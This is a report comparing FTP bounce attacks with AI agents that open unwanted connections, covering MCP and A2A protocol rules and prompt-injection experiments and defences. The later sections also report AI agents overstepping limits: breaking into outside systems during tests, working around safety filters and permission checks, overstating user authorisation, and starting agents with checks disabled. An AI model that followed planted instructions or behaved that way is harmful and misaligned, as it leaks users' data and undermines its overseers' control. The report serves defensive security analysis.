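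CWE classifies SSRF as a type of unintended intermediary, a category that also includes the bounce attack. In SSRF, the web address takes the place of the six numbers in the PORT command. As in a bounce attack, the request appears to come from the server, it may get past a firewall, and an attacker can repeat it to scan ports. Unlike a bounced FTP connection, SSRF can also show the attacker the target's reply, if the web server displays what it fetched. CWE reports that in April 2026 attackers scanned ports through a language-model toolkit that would load images from arbitrary addresses.

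In cross-site request forgery, a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in, and the browser automatically adds the visitor's login credentials. In *ACLs don't*, Close attributes this attack to access control lists, which record who may use each resource. He argues that these lists can't produce correct decisions when more than two parties are involved, because messages don't preserve the necessary information. The bounce attack also involves three parties.

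### Do capabilities solve the problem?

A capability system can still contain a confused deputy. In 2026 Karp asked whether anyone had proved this impossible, and Leslie replied with a counterexample. A program could keep its capabilities in a table and let the client choose one, so the client could again pick a resource it has no right to. Miller and colleagues had given a similar warning about someone who tries every key on the ring to open a door. In the 2026 discussion Miller said that a deputy is safe if it uses only capabilities to designate resources. He added that many normal programs can't meet such a severe restriction, though he thinks most of them aren't vulnerable anyway.

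Rajani and colleagues examined the question mathematically, using a small programming language. They considered a program safe if, for every memory location the attacker wants to change, the attacker can affect the final value only if the attacker could have written that value there directly. They proved that capabilities prevent attacks in which the attacker passes the deputy a location the attacker has no right to change.

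Capabilities don't prevent an attacker from influencing what a deputy writes with a capability the deputy already has. In one example, the attacker puts 42 in a location it can change, and the deputy copies that number to a location the attacker can't change. Similarly, an FTP server might have a capability to a mail service for sending its own notices. If it copied a client's text into those notices, the client could influence the mail without naming a destination.

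Rajani and colleagues found restrictions under which capabilities would stop every such attack, but concluded that the restrictions made the language useless for nearly all practical purposes. Their alternative is provenance tracking, which labels each value according to the least trusted source that influenced it. The system then blocks any attempt to write an attacker-influenced value to a protected location. They proved that the complete version prevents all confused deputy attacks in their language, but it requires more work at run time.

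Another objection is that capabilities leave someone else with the hard decision of which capabilities each program should receive. In the UT Austin slides, an administrator decides this for the compiler. Bill Frantz makes a similar point about the programming language E in a mailing-list message, *Capability Myths Demolished*. An E program receives its authority when it starts, so anyone who wants to keep it off the network must start it without a network capability. Nico argues in *Do capabilities work?* that because programs can pass capabilities on, people need a policy about who may receive them, and that this "begins to resemble ACLs".

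Miller and colleagues answer part of this objection. In the systems they favour, Alice can pass a capability to Bob only if she already has a capability to communicate with him, so withholding that communication capability prevents the transfer. She can also give Bob access through an intermediate object that she can later switch off. But these controls don't ensure that Alice grants the right access. Mike Stay raised this in the 2025 discussion of Alice's files. A capability can keep Bob from naming the wrong file, but if Alice also wants each file to contain only words with the right letter, the capability she issues has to enforce that, and using capabilities won't help if she forgets to include the rule.

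Moving the decision can still help, because the person who hands out a capability often knows more about its purpose than the program that uses it. In a version of FTP with capabilities, server A could give its logged-in client a capability for one incoming data connection. The client would pass it to server B, which would present it to A when connecting. B would no longer have to guess from an address whether the client may use A. A client with no right to the internal mail service would have no capability for that service to pass on. But the mail service would have to require a capability and stop accepting connections just because they came from the FTP server's address.

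## Three places an AI agent can occupy in the FTP pattern

An AI agent takes the FTP server's place when its own tool opens a connection, and the client's place when it tells another service to connect. An agent can also accept a return address from another program and later send results there, which puts it in the server's place again. Two current protocols for agents allow all of these arrangements. Both protocols include warnings about badly chosen destinations, but most of the specific checks they describe are only recommended.

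### Who chooses and who connects

When the bookkeeper's agent fetches a supplier's price list, the download tool opens the connection from the machine where the agent's software runs. The supplier's web server receives that machine's network address and any login the tool uses, such as one from a browser profile in which the bookkeeper is signed in to the supplier's site. The server can't determine whether the bookkeeper typed the web address or the agent copied it from a page, where a prompt injection may have put it.

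Suppose the bookkeeper wants to move old accounts from one online storage company to another. The agent could ask the new company's server to fetch the files directly from the old one. This is a third-party transfer with the agent as the client. The old company's server receives a connection from the new company's server. It will probably require a credential before it releases the files, and the agent may have to pass one on.

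A return address comes from the program that requests the work. A supplier's agent might ask the bookkeeper's agent for a list of unpaid invoices and give a web address for the answer. When the list is ready, the bookkeeper's system connects to that address. This arrangement is the closest to a PORT command, because one program gives another an address in a field meant for it, and the connection follows later.

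In the table, "agent system" means the model together with the harness and tools that the same operator runs.

| | FTP server after a PORT command | Agent's own tool connects | Agent directs another service | Agent sends results to a return address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's place in FTP terms | (no agent) | server | client | server |
| Who chooses the destination | the client | the model, often from its principal's words or from text it has read | the agent | the program that asked for the work |
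| Who connects | the FTP server | the agent system | the other service | the agent system |
| Whose network position counts | the FTP server's | the agent system's | the other service's | the agent system's |
| Whose credentials count | none on the data connection | any that the tool can use | the service's own, or some that the agent passes on | in A2A, those the requesting program specified |
| What the receiving machine can see | the FTP server's address and any file it sends | the agent system's address, the request and any credentials | the service's address, the request and any credentials | the agent system's address, the results and any credentials |

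In every column, the receiving machine sees who connected but not who chose the destination, unless the request happens to include that information.

The same tool call can put the agent in either of two places, depending on who runs the tool. If the download tool runs on the bookkeeper's computer, it can reach whatever that computer can reach, perhaps including an office printer or an internal web page. If another company runs the tool on its own servers, the agent is a client, and the connection comes from that company's network. The model may have no information about who runs the tool.

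### The two protocols and their keywords

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to tools and data, while the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets independent agents communicate (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, hosts both.

In MCP, a program called an MCP server offers tools, and an MCP client inside the AI application sends the model's tool calls to that server. The current version came out on 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits.

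In A2A, the client is the program that asks for work, and it may itself be an agent. The A2A server is the remote agent that does the work. Google launched the protocol in April 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, and it has since reached version 1.0.

Both specifications use capitalized words to show how binding a rule is. MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason, and MAY marks an option. Software can therefore comply with either protocol without following every SHOULD.

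### Web addresses as tool arguments

*Tools* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification that covers tool calls, uses the example of a weather tool that takes a city name or zip code as its argument. A download tool would take a web address instead. The MCP server runs the tool and makes the connection.

MCP servers MUST validate all tool inputs and MUST implement proper access controls. These rules cover web addresses but don't define which destinations are acceptable. The developer of a download tool has to decide whether a well-formed address is enough, as it was for a PORT command in 1985, or whether the server should also refuse to contact some machines.

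The rules for the AI application are weaker. It SHOULD show the user a tool's inputs before sending the call, to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration" (data leaving without permission). A person SHOULD always be able to deny a call. A user who sees the address may notice that it is wrong, but an application can comply without showing it.

MCP's advice on another kind of argument, called a handle, is closer to Hardy's distinction between naming a resource and having the right to use it. An MCP server might create a shopping basket and return a handle that identifies it, which the model includes in later calls. The specification describes a handle on a server with logins as "a name, not a capability", so the server should check on every call whether the caller may use that basket. On a server without logins, anyone who has the handle can use the basket, so the handle should be hard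 to guess and should expire. A web address also only names its destination, but an MCP server often can't look up whether the caller may use a machine that someone else runs.

*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) proposes more specific rules for servers that accept web addresses. It is an internet draft from June 2026, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft is one author's proposal, not a standard, and it expires on 3 December 2026.

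Under Syed's rules, an MCP server MUST check the IP address behind a web address at the moment it connects, because the name can lead to a different machine later. It SHOULD block connections to private networks and to its own machine, and SHOULD NOT follow redirects by default. If it follows one, the new destination MUST pass the same check. Syed also recommends that the operating system or container restrict the server's outgoing connections, so that the limit doesn't depend on the server's own code.

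The current version of MCP has two binding security requirements, the MUSTs on input validation and access control, so the draft's claim that MCP has none is wrong for that version. But those rules leave the details open, and Syed cites public reports of SSRF in two MCP servers. One, from the MCP project's own collection, fetches web pages. The other, from Microsoft, controls a browser and may have access to the user's logged-in sessions, so a badly chosen address could expose the user's accounts as well as internal machines. Syed also wrote a scanner for such flaws but reports results only on servers set up for testing, so the results don't show how common the flaws are.

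### Asking another agent to connect

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets a message contain either a file or a web address for the file. If an agent sends only the address, the remote agent has to fetch the file itself, from its own network position. The sending agent is then in the FTP client's place. The specification requires remote agents to validate all input parameters before processing them, but this again leaves the developer to decide which destinations are acceptable.

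The requesting agent gets the remote agent's address from an agent card, a published description of what the remote agent can do and how to reach it. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, calls an unverified card "a URL a stranger chose for you". An attacker can copy a trusted agent's description into a false card and change only the address. The requesting agent would then send its task and any files to the wrong machine.

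Version 1.0 explains how to sign an agent card so that a client can detect changes, but signatures are optional. Ghumare adds that a valid signature doesn't show whether the organisation behind the card deserves the work. FTP had no equivalent of the agent card, since the user normally chose which servers to log in to.

An agent can use both protocols in the same task. Syed describes a case where an agent reads text that leads it to call an MCP tool on an internal service and then delegate a task to a second agent, which inherits the trust that others place in the first. This pattern is possible but has no documented incidents, and Syed leaves it for further analysis.

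### Return addresses in A2A

Some A2A tasks take hours or days. A client can check for updates at intervals or keep a connection open to receive them. In both cases the client opens the connection, as in FTP's passive mode.

The client can instead register a web address called a webhook. When the task changes, the server connects to the webhook and sends a push notification, much as in FTP's active mode. A2A makes push notifications optional for servers, whereas the 1985 FTP standard required servers to support PORT.

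The webhook address is the only field the client has to fill in when it registers. The server MUST check that the client has access to the task, but this check doesn't show whether the client has any right to the machine at the webhook address. An FTP login had the same limit. The registration lasts until the task ends or the client deletes it, and the server MUST try to deliver each notification at least once.

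Before version 1.0, A2A Protocol's *Streaming & Asynchronous Operations in A2A* warned that servers "SHOULD NOT blindly trust" an address from a client. A malicious client could give the address of a service inside the server's network, which would be server-side request forgery (SSRF). It could also give the address of an unrelated company's machine and use A2A servers to flood it with traffic.

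Version 1.0 keeps the warning as a recommendation. Servers SHOULD validate webhook addresses by rejecting those on private networks or the server's own machine, and by using allowlists where appropriate. A server that checks nothing can therefore still comply, but it MUST attempt delivery. The two errors listed for the registration step mean that the server doesn't support push notifications or that the task doesn't exist. As with PORT, neither means that the server refuses the destination, though a server could return a general error for invalid input.

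The earlier documentation also suggests a check that FTP lacked. Before sending any real notification, the server sends a random token to the webhook and waits for the right response. In the earlier FTP example, a check like this could have distinguished the two connections on high ports, because the second FTP server could confirm that it expected a file and the internal web server could not. But the server has to contact the machine once to run the check. The check also offers no protection when the webhook belongs to the attacker, who will confirm it. The push notification rules in version 1.0 don't include this step.

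Unlike in FTP, the client can specify credentials for its webhook, and the server MUST include them in each notification. The receiver MUST verify them, which protects the webhook against forged notifications. But an internal service that doesn't use A2A doesn't check them, and it may accept the request because of the server's network position.

The earlier documentation allowed a server to send a notification with just the task's identifier and new state, and the client would normally then fetch the result over its own connection. In version 1.0, a notification can contain the result itself. Ghumare explains that the webhook receives everything the client would have received over an open connection. So if a supplier's agent gives the wrong return address for the list of unpaid invoices, whoever controls that address may get the list.

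### Addresses that arrive during login

An MCP server may require a login, and the client then has to find the authorisation server, a separate program that handles the login and issues access tokens. For connections over the web, the process works roughly like this:

1. The client contacts the MCP server. The server refuses the request and can include the address of a metadata document in its refusal.
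2. The client fetches the document, which names at least one authorisation server.
3. The client fetches that authorisation server's metadata, which gives the addresses for logging in and for obtaining a token.
4. The client sends the user to the login address and then requests a token from the other one.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) server supplies the first address and can influence the rest through the documents. The previous version of the MCP specification requires the client to use the metadata address in the refusal if there is one. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July 2026 version gives clearer instructions for this search. The client software follows the addresses by itself, without a tool call, so the model's ability to recognise suspicious instructions doesn't help.

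The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a malicious MCP server could direct a client to internal machines, or to the service that gives a cloud computer its credentials. Error messages might also reveal which internal machines exist, as an FTP server's replies do in a port scan. The client's request for a token sends data to its destination, so it could also change something there.

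For clients that run on a server, the guidance has one general requirement. They MUST consider SSRF and implement appropriate mitigations when they fetch these addresses. The specific measures are recommendations:

- Clients SHOULD require encrypted connections in production.
- They SHOULD block private and reserved ranges of IP addresses.
- They SHOULD apply the same checks to any address that a redirect leads to.
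- Operators SHOULD consider an egress proxy, a relay for outgoing requests that can block internal destinations.

The guidance is stricter about the type of address. For the login page, clients MUST accept only ordinary web addresses and MUST reject types of address that could run code or open local files. A web address that leads to an internal machine would meet these requirements.

The authorisation server can also be the party that opens the connection. An MCP client may identify itself with the web address of a document that describes it, and the authorisation server SHOULD fetch that document. An unknown client can therefore choose an address for the server to contact, possibly a private administration page. The server MUST check that the document contains the same web address, but it can do so only after it has connected.

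The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*, part of the current specification, states that authorisation servers SHOULD consider SSRF when they fetch these documents and MUST consider the security section of the underlying login draft, which also covers SSRF. A requirement to consider a risk is hard to enforce, because a developer can meet it without adding a check.

MCP has a firmer rule for the return address in a login. After the user logs in, the authorisation server sends the user's browser back to the client at this address with a temporary code. The server MUST check that the address exactly matches the one the client registered. This prevents a later change of address, but it doesn't show that the client was honest when it registered. MCP's documentation uses "confused deputy" for an attack on this process in which an attacker registers a new client and benefits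 from consent the user gave to another one.

The July 2026 version also deals with a connection that clients rarely need. A tool's description can refer to a definition at another web address, and software might connect there automatically to read it. Model Context Protocol (2026) includes new rules for resolving such references in its list of changes, and the Agentic AI Foundation tells developers not to fetch them automatically over the network. Login connections are harder to avoid, since a client with no prior arrangement with an MCP server may have no other way to find out where to log in.

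## How an agent comes to make a connection nobody asked for

Four things can lead an AI agent to open a connection its principal didn't want. Someone may have planted instructions in material the agent reads. The software around the model may connect automatically, for instance to show a preview of a link. The model may misread a request. It may also understand the request but go beyond it in pursuit of a goal, with no attacker involved. Researchers have measured the effect of planted instructions much more than the other causes. In one experiment, such instructions led a small model to contact an attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs, and the answer the user received usually looked harmless.

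### Four causes

In a prompt injection, such as the one in the supplier's price list, whoever planted the instruction chooses where the agent connects, as the client in a bounce attack chooses where the FTP server connects.

An agent's software can open connections automatically, without a planted line. If the bookkeeper pastes an email containing a link into the conversation, the software might fetch the linked page's title and description for a preview. The bookkeeper didn't ask for this, and the model didn't have to write a tool call. A web server can also redirect a request by answering with another address, and the software then connects there. A person who approved one address may therefore get a connection to another.

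An agent can misread a request. For example, a bookkeeper asks it to send the monthly figures to Anna, and it picks the wrong Anna from the address book. No outsider influenced the choice.

An agent can also understand a request correctly and still do too much. If the supplier's website requires a login that the bookkeeper doesn't have, the agent might find a colleague's password in a shared folder and use it. It would get the price list, but nobody gave it permission to log in as the colleague.

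These cases differ in what would have prevented the connection. Deleting the planted line would prevent the injection, turning off previews would prevent the automatic fetch, and giving Anna's surname would probably prevent the misreading. When an agent exceeds a clear request, there may be no harmful text or ambiguity to remove.

*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent security, sorts threats by source into faults inside the agent, attacks by outsiders, and problems that arise when the agent interacts with tools or other agents. Planted instructions are attacks by outsiders. Most misreadings are faults inside the agent, though the survey puts failures in calling tools under interaction. An agent that exceeds its task fits most closely under badly aligned values, which the survey also counts as an internal fault. The survey has no separate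 category for link previews.

Xu and colleagues trace prompt injection to what they call "instruction boundary collapse", a failure to keep commands separate from content. FTP sends commands and files over separate connections, but a language model receives its principal's words and the contents of a file in the same stream of text.

The causes can also combine. An automatic preview can bring planted instructions into that text before the user has seen the page.

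### The Silent Egress experiment

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a malicious web page could make an agent send a request that its user hadn't asked for. Egress is network traffic leaving the system in which an agent runs. The researchers, who work at eBay, ran everything on their own machines with made-up secrets.

Their agent used a version of the Qwen language model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model acquires in training. This is small by current standards. In every run, the user supplied a link and asked for a summary of the page. The run then went like this:

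1. The agent's software fetched the page automatically.
2. It added text from the page to the model's context, which is all the text the model processes when it generates a response. The context also contained the user's secrets.
3. The model could call a tool that makes web requests, and planted instructions on the page told it to contact the attacker's server.
4. The model gave the user its final answer.

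The researchers ran the attacker's server themselves and recorded every request that reached it. They counted a run as a successful attack if at least one request arrived, so they didn't have to infer what the model had done from its answer.

The tests varied in three ways. The instructions were in the page's title, its description, its main text or the text of a link. The link led to the page directly or through up to three redirects. The instructions were either simple, calling for one request, or more complicated, calling for several. This gave 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, each run 30 times, for 480 runs in total.

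At least one request reached the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88%). The simple instructions worked in 238 of 240 runs and the complicated ones in 185 of 240. Lan and colleagues think the model sometimes lost track of the longer instructions. When the instructions were simple, the position of the text made little difference, so an attacker wouldn't need to control the visible part of a page.

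Redirects didn't make much difference either. The attack succeeded in 213 of 240 runs with redirects and 210 of 240 without them. The agent's software followed the redirects, and the model then behaved as it did when the link led straight to the page.

In about 400 of the successful runs (95%), the final answer looked harmless, and the private data left only in the web requests. A user who read the answer would have had no reason to suspect a leak, and a safety filter that checked only the model's answers would have missed it. Lan and colleagues therefore argue that tests of agents should record network traffic as well as text.

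They also ran 120 controls with pages that contained no planted instructions, and no request reached the attacker's server. The planted text therefore almost certainly caused the requests in the other runs. The controls don't show how often the agent makes mistaken connections in general, because the researchers counted only requests to that one server, and a harmless page would presumably not have given the model the server's address.

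Lan and colleagues call the agent a confused deputy, but it is confused in a different way from Hardy's compiler, which mixed up two sources of authority. The agent in the experiment has one user and can't reliably tell whether an instruction to connect is what that user wants. The attacker also needs less technical knowledge than in an FTP bounce attack, which requires a PORT command with six numbers in the right form. The planted text can be ordinary language, which the model turns into a correct tool call.

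The researchers also distinguish between "indirect" injection, in which the user asks for the material that contains the instructions, and "implicit" injection, in which software brings it in automatically. Their experiment doesn't separate the two very cleanly, because the user asked for a summary of the page but not for the hidden description that came with it. An agent that fetches every link in a conversation, including links the user only mentions, would be a clearer case of automatic behaviour.

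The 88% figure doesn't carry over to commercial agents. Lan and colleagues tested only one small model, put the secrets directly into its context, gave it hardly any standing instructions, and spelled out how to call the tool. They acknowledge that these choices favoured the attacker. They also call their success rates a lower bound, because a determined attacker could improve on their simple attack texts. Better attack texts could raise the rate and a less favourable set-up could lower it, so another agent's rate could fall on either side of 88%.

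### Which defences stopped the requests

The researchers then tested defences against one version of the attack, in which the agent directly reached a page with simple instructions in its main text. They ran each defence 30 times.

| Defence | Runs in which the model tried to contact the attacker | Runs in which a request got through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 (100%) | 30 (100%) |
| Stricter system prompt | 20 (66.7%) | 20 (66.7%) |
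| Delimiters | 30 (100%) | 30 (100%) |
| Stricter system prompt and delimiters | 17 (56.7%) | 17 (56.7%) |
| Allowlist | 30 (100%) | 0 |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 25 (83.3%) | 0 |
| Filter for sensitive words | 7 (23.3%) | 0 |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0 | 0 |
| All of these together | 0 | 0 |

The stricter system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, told the model to follow only the user and to treat web content as data. The delimiters marked the start and end of the page's text, with a note that anything between them was untrusted. Both defences depend on the model following one piece of text and ignoring another.

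Delimiters alone had no effect. Adding them to the stricter prompt reduced successful attacks from 20 to 17, but with so few runs this could easily be chance. The 95% confidence intervals for the success rate are roughly 49% to 81% with the prompt alone and 39% to 73% with both. The prompt helped compared with no defence, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded, with or without delimiters.

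With an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations, the model was just as easy to mislead as before. It tried to contact the attacker in all 30 runs, but the software blocked every attempt because the address wasn't on the list.

The test was easy for an allowlist. The list contained three addresses belonging to a fictional company and one reserved for examples, and the researchers deliberately chose an attacker's address that was clearly not on it. The zero therefore shows that the software enforced the list, as any correct implementation should. It doesn't show how an allowlist would perform if the attacker had some control over a permitted site, which Lan and colleagues name as one of the difficulties of using such lists in practice.

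The filters also stopped every request. The model tried to make one in only 25 runs with the filter for suspicious addresses, 7 with the filter for sensitive words, and none with the filter for random-looking text. These counts are puzzling because a filter, like an allowlist, acts after the model has written a tool call, so it shouldn't change how often the model tries.

Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking text "when such monitoring is active", but they describe no way for the model to know that the filter was active. For the sensitive-word filter, they suggest that the model sometimes rewrote the secret in another form. The filter should then have missed those requests and let them reach the attacker, but none did. An unreported difference between the test conditions might explain the numbers. Without an explanation, the results are weak evidence that these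 two content filters work.

### Injection rates for frontier models

*Silent Egress* didn't test frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time, which are much larger than the model it used. It argues that they might be more vulnerable, since a model that is better at following instructions might also be better at following planted ones. Developers' own tests mostly report much lower attack success rates, although the rates depend heavily on what the agent is doing and how many attempts the attacker gets.

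Both effects appear in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document of test results that Anthropic published with the model in February 2026. According to VentureBeat, no attack succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had risen to 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

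If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative success rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt, since 1 − 0.822⁸ is about 0.79. The slower rise suggests that some test situations were much harder to attack than others. An attack can therefore work nearly every time in a few situations even when its average success rate is much lower.

Anthropic's next results were better in some settings. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Digital Applied (2026), a company that analysed the system card, reports that adaptive attacks on the model in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the text after seeing which attempts fail. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far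 on a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, is less favourable. It reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that the system card presented this quietly "beneath a reassuring headline". The two accounts can be compatible, because Anthropic's own summary rated Mythos 5 better than one earlier model and worse than another on coding and computer-use safety tests.

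In September Anthropic released an updated model as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The *System Card* (2026) calls it Anthropic's most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

OpenAI published figures for another model, GPT-6 Sol, in October in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions but only 97.13% of indirect ones. It therefore failed against about one in 10,000 direct attempts and about one in 35 indirect ones. The indirect figure matters more for an agent that reads web pages and files from strangers.

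These percentages measure how often an agent fails when someone attacks it. The chance that an ordinary web page will mislead an agent is a different figure, because most pages contain no planted instructions. An outsider who can plant text in many places, or try repeatedly, can still succeed against a model with a low failure rate. By contrast, an FTP server with the same-address rule refuses to connect to another address however often the client tries.

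Low failure rates on familiar tests also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models have "saturated" commonly used robustness tests, meaning the tests no longer reveal many differences or weaknesses. OpenAI therefore trained another model, GPT-Red, to search for attacks automatically. The same model may fail more often on a test with stronger attacks.

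### Flaws in two Microsoft products

Security researchers have also found prompt injection flaws in products that companies already use. One, listed as CVE-2026-21520 in a public catalogue of software flaws, affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Microsoft's catalogue entry, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), confirms that an attacker without a login could view sensitive information over a network. No user had to click or approve anything. Microsoft rated the severity at 7.5 out of 10.

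The entry classes the flaw as command injection, a weakness in which a program fails to neutralise parts of its input that can act as commands. It doesn't mention prompt injection. That explanation comes from Capsule Security, which reported the flaw. According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), Capsule found that an outsider could put instructions into a form that an agent later read, and that the agent could then send data to the attacker's server. The form's owners wanted strangers to fill it in, so the instructions arrived through normal use of the form.

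Microsoft's entry lists an official fix. In January, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a note recording no known exploitation. Claw Times dates the fix to 15 January 2026 but reports Capsule's claim that it didn't fully stop data from leaving. Microsoft's entry doesn't address this claim, but it was last updated on 1 April, about two weeks before news outlets reported Capsule's findings.

Capsule found a similar flaw in Agentforce, an agent product from Salesforce. Claw Times reports that Salesforce fixed the specific case and now, by default, has a person confirm actions that its agents take by email.

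Another flaw, CVE-2026-42824, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a worker's email and files. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes how researchers at the security company Varonis combined three weaknesses. Clicking a malicious link started the attack by making Copilot search for private data. Another weakness involved server-side request forgery (SSRF) in Bing, Microsoft's search engine. TechRadar reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw in June 2026.

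The request in this attack seemed to come from the user, who had only opened a link and never meant to send a request, as with the Java applet in CERT/CC's FTP example. An outsider also used another company's server to make a connection from a more trusted position, as in an FTP bounce attack.

### Misread requests

There is much less evidence on how often agents connect to the wrong place because they misread a request. In their survey, Xu and colleagues list several faults that could cause this, including misperceiving input, losing track of earlier context, and calling tools incorrectly. They find that such faults can do more harm in an agent than in a chatbot, because the agent acts on its mistakes. For example, an agent that confuses two suppliers may send one supplier's contract to the other.

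In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or invent input it had never received, but somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of permission that it couldn't verify. Such a model might believe a false claim in a conversation that the finance director had approved sending the accounts to an outside auditor. It would then be wrong about who had authorised the connection, even if it understood the destination correctly.

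These results don't give a rate for mistaken connections. Prompt injection is easier to measure because a researcher can plant the text and watch for requests to one known server. Counting misreadings requires deciding what each user meant, and people may disagree when the request was vague.

### Going beyond the request without an attacker

The clearest examples of agents doing more than they were asked come from cybersecurity tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking such a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the independent evaluator METR described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). In a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test the same month, Claude Mythos 5 acted without authorisation against a real outside software project, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's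 incident* (October 2026).

An agent can make a connection nobody asked for even if no outsider has planted instructions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes recent incidents in which testers asked AI systems only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, but the systems took unauthorised actions, some of which affected real targets outside the limits of the test.

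AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing the model did could affect a real machine. GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised action more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such activity to measure what the model would attempt, so the results don't show how often an attempt would succeed in the released product.

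These cybersecurity tests may also overstate the risk in ordinary office work, because the agent being tested already has a task that involves attacking something. Its error is to attack the wrong target or go too far. An agent that copies prices into a spreadsheet would have to start an attack when its task involves none.

Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, which is closer to everyday conditions. It found rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model started other agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic judged that in these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate aim.

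The company puts the total at less than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds of them in a long task, so the share of tasks affected could be considerably higher. The count also includes only the cases that the monitoring caught.

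## Does the comparison between FTP servers and AI agents hold?

The comparison holds well when an outsider picks a destination that an agent can reach and the outsider can't. It holds partly when an agent leaks data to a machine that anyone can reach. It fails when an agent departs from its instructions without outside influence.

No published work appears to develop the comparison in full. CWE's catalogue comes closest, putting the bounce attack and server-side request forgery (SSRF) in the same category and including language-model software among its examples of SSRF. GCVE's *CWE 441*, a list of known flaws in that category, includes an entry on an FTP server, titled "FileZilla Server PORT confused deputy". Several papers also describe AI agents as confused deputies. The argument below combines these sources.

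### The argument in four premises

1. A program opens a connection to a destination that it takes from someone else's message.
2. The program can reach machines that the sender of the message can't.
3. The program checks that the destination has a valid form, but not that the sender has a right to use it.
4. The receiving machine decides whether to accept the connection by who connects, not by who chose the destination.

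If all four are true, a sender who names a suitable machine can get the program to open a connection that the sender has no right to make, and neither the program nor the receiving machine will stop it. We can't tell from this argument how often that happens.

Each FTP fix makes one premise false. In passive mode, the server takes no destination from the client. A firewall between the server and the internal machines limits what the server can reach. Under the same-address rule, the server checks that the address is the client's own as well as correctly formed. A service that requires a password no longer relies on the FTP server's address.

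### Taking a destination from a message

In active mode, an FTP server always gets its destination from the client. An agent often gets one from a web page, a file or another program, but its principal may type the address, or a tool may have a fixed destination, as a weather tool does.

In an AI agent, a model also processes the message before any connection is opened. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026), a study of agents that operate web services for their users, notes that an agent may pass on a user's input unchanged, rewrite it, refuse it or add steps of its own. An FTP server can only accept or refuse a PORT command.

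### Reaching more than the sender can

Bernstein calls the bounce attack "connection laundering" and considers it a security hole whenever the server has special authorisation to connect somewhere. A public FTP server without such authorisation doesn't let the attacker connect anywhere new. The attacker can still use it to hide, and can make a connection very hard to trace by passing it through several such servers.

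Agents vary in the same way. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) built a test application called TicketOracle for *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*. In it, an AI assistant answers questions about concerts and has one tool, which fetches any web address. The machine that runs the assistant also runs an administration service that can show and delete user records. That service accepts connections only from its own machine, so the assistant can reach it but an outsider can't. An agent that has no logins and can reach only the public web would have no such advantage over an outsider.

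### Checking the form but not the right

The 1985 FTP standard had servers check the format of a PORT command and whether the user had logged in, but not which machine the command named. *AgentLens* (2026) describes a similar gap in Aider, a programming agent. A file in a software project listed the address of a cloud computer's credential service as a source of documentation, and Aider's task included fetching it. Aider asked the user to confirm, and the user agreed on the basis of that false description. Aider then made the request without checking whether the address was internal.

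This kind of check is easy to leave out. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had to restore missing code in LocalAI, a program for running AI models. One function had to fetch whatever an address pointed to, including files on the server's own disk. The model's code passed all 12 functional tests but failed all 11 security tests because it would read files outside the permitted directory. None of the models tested limited reads to that directory.

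The paper explains that the limit is a policy set by whoever deploys the server, and "is not visible from inside the function that reads them". The test examined code that a model wrote, not an agent's own tool calls, but the FTP specification had a similar omission.

### Judging by who connects

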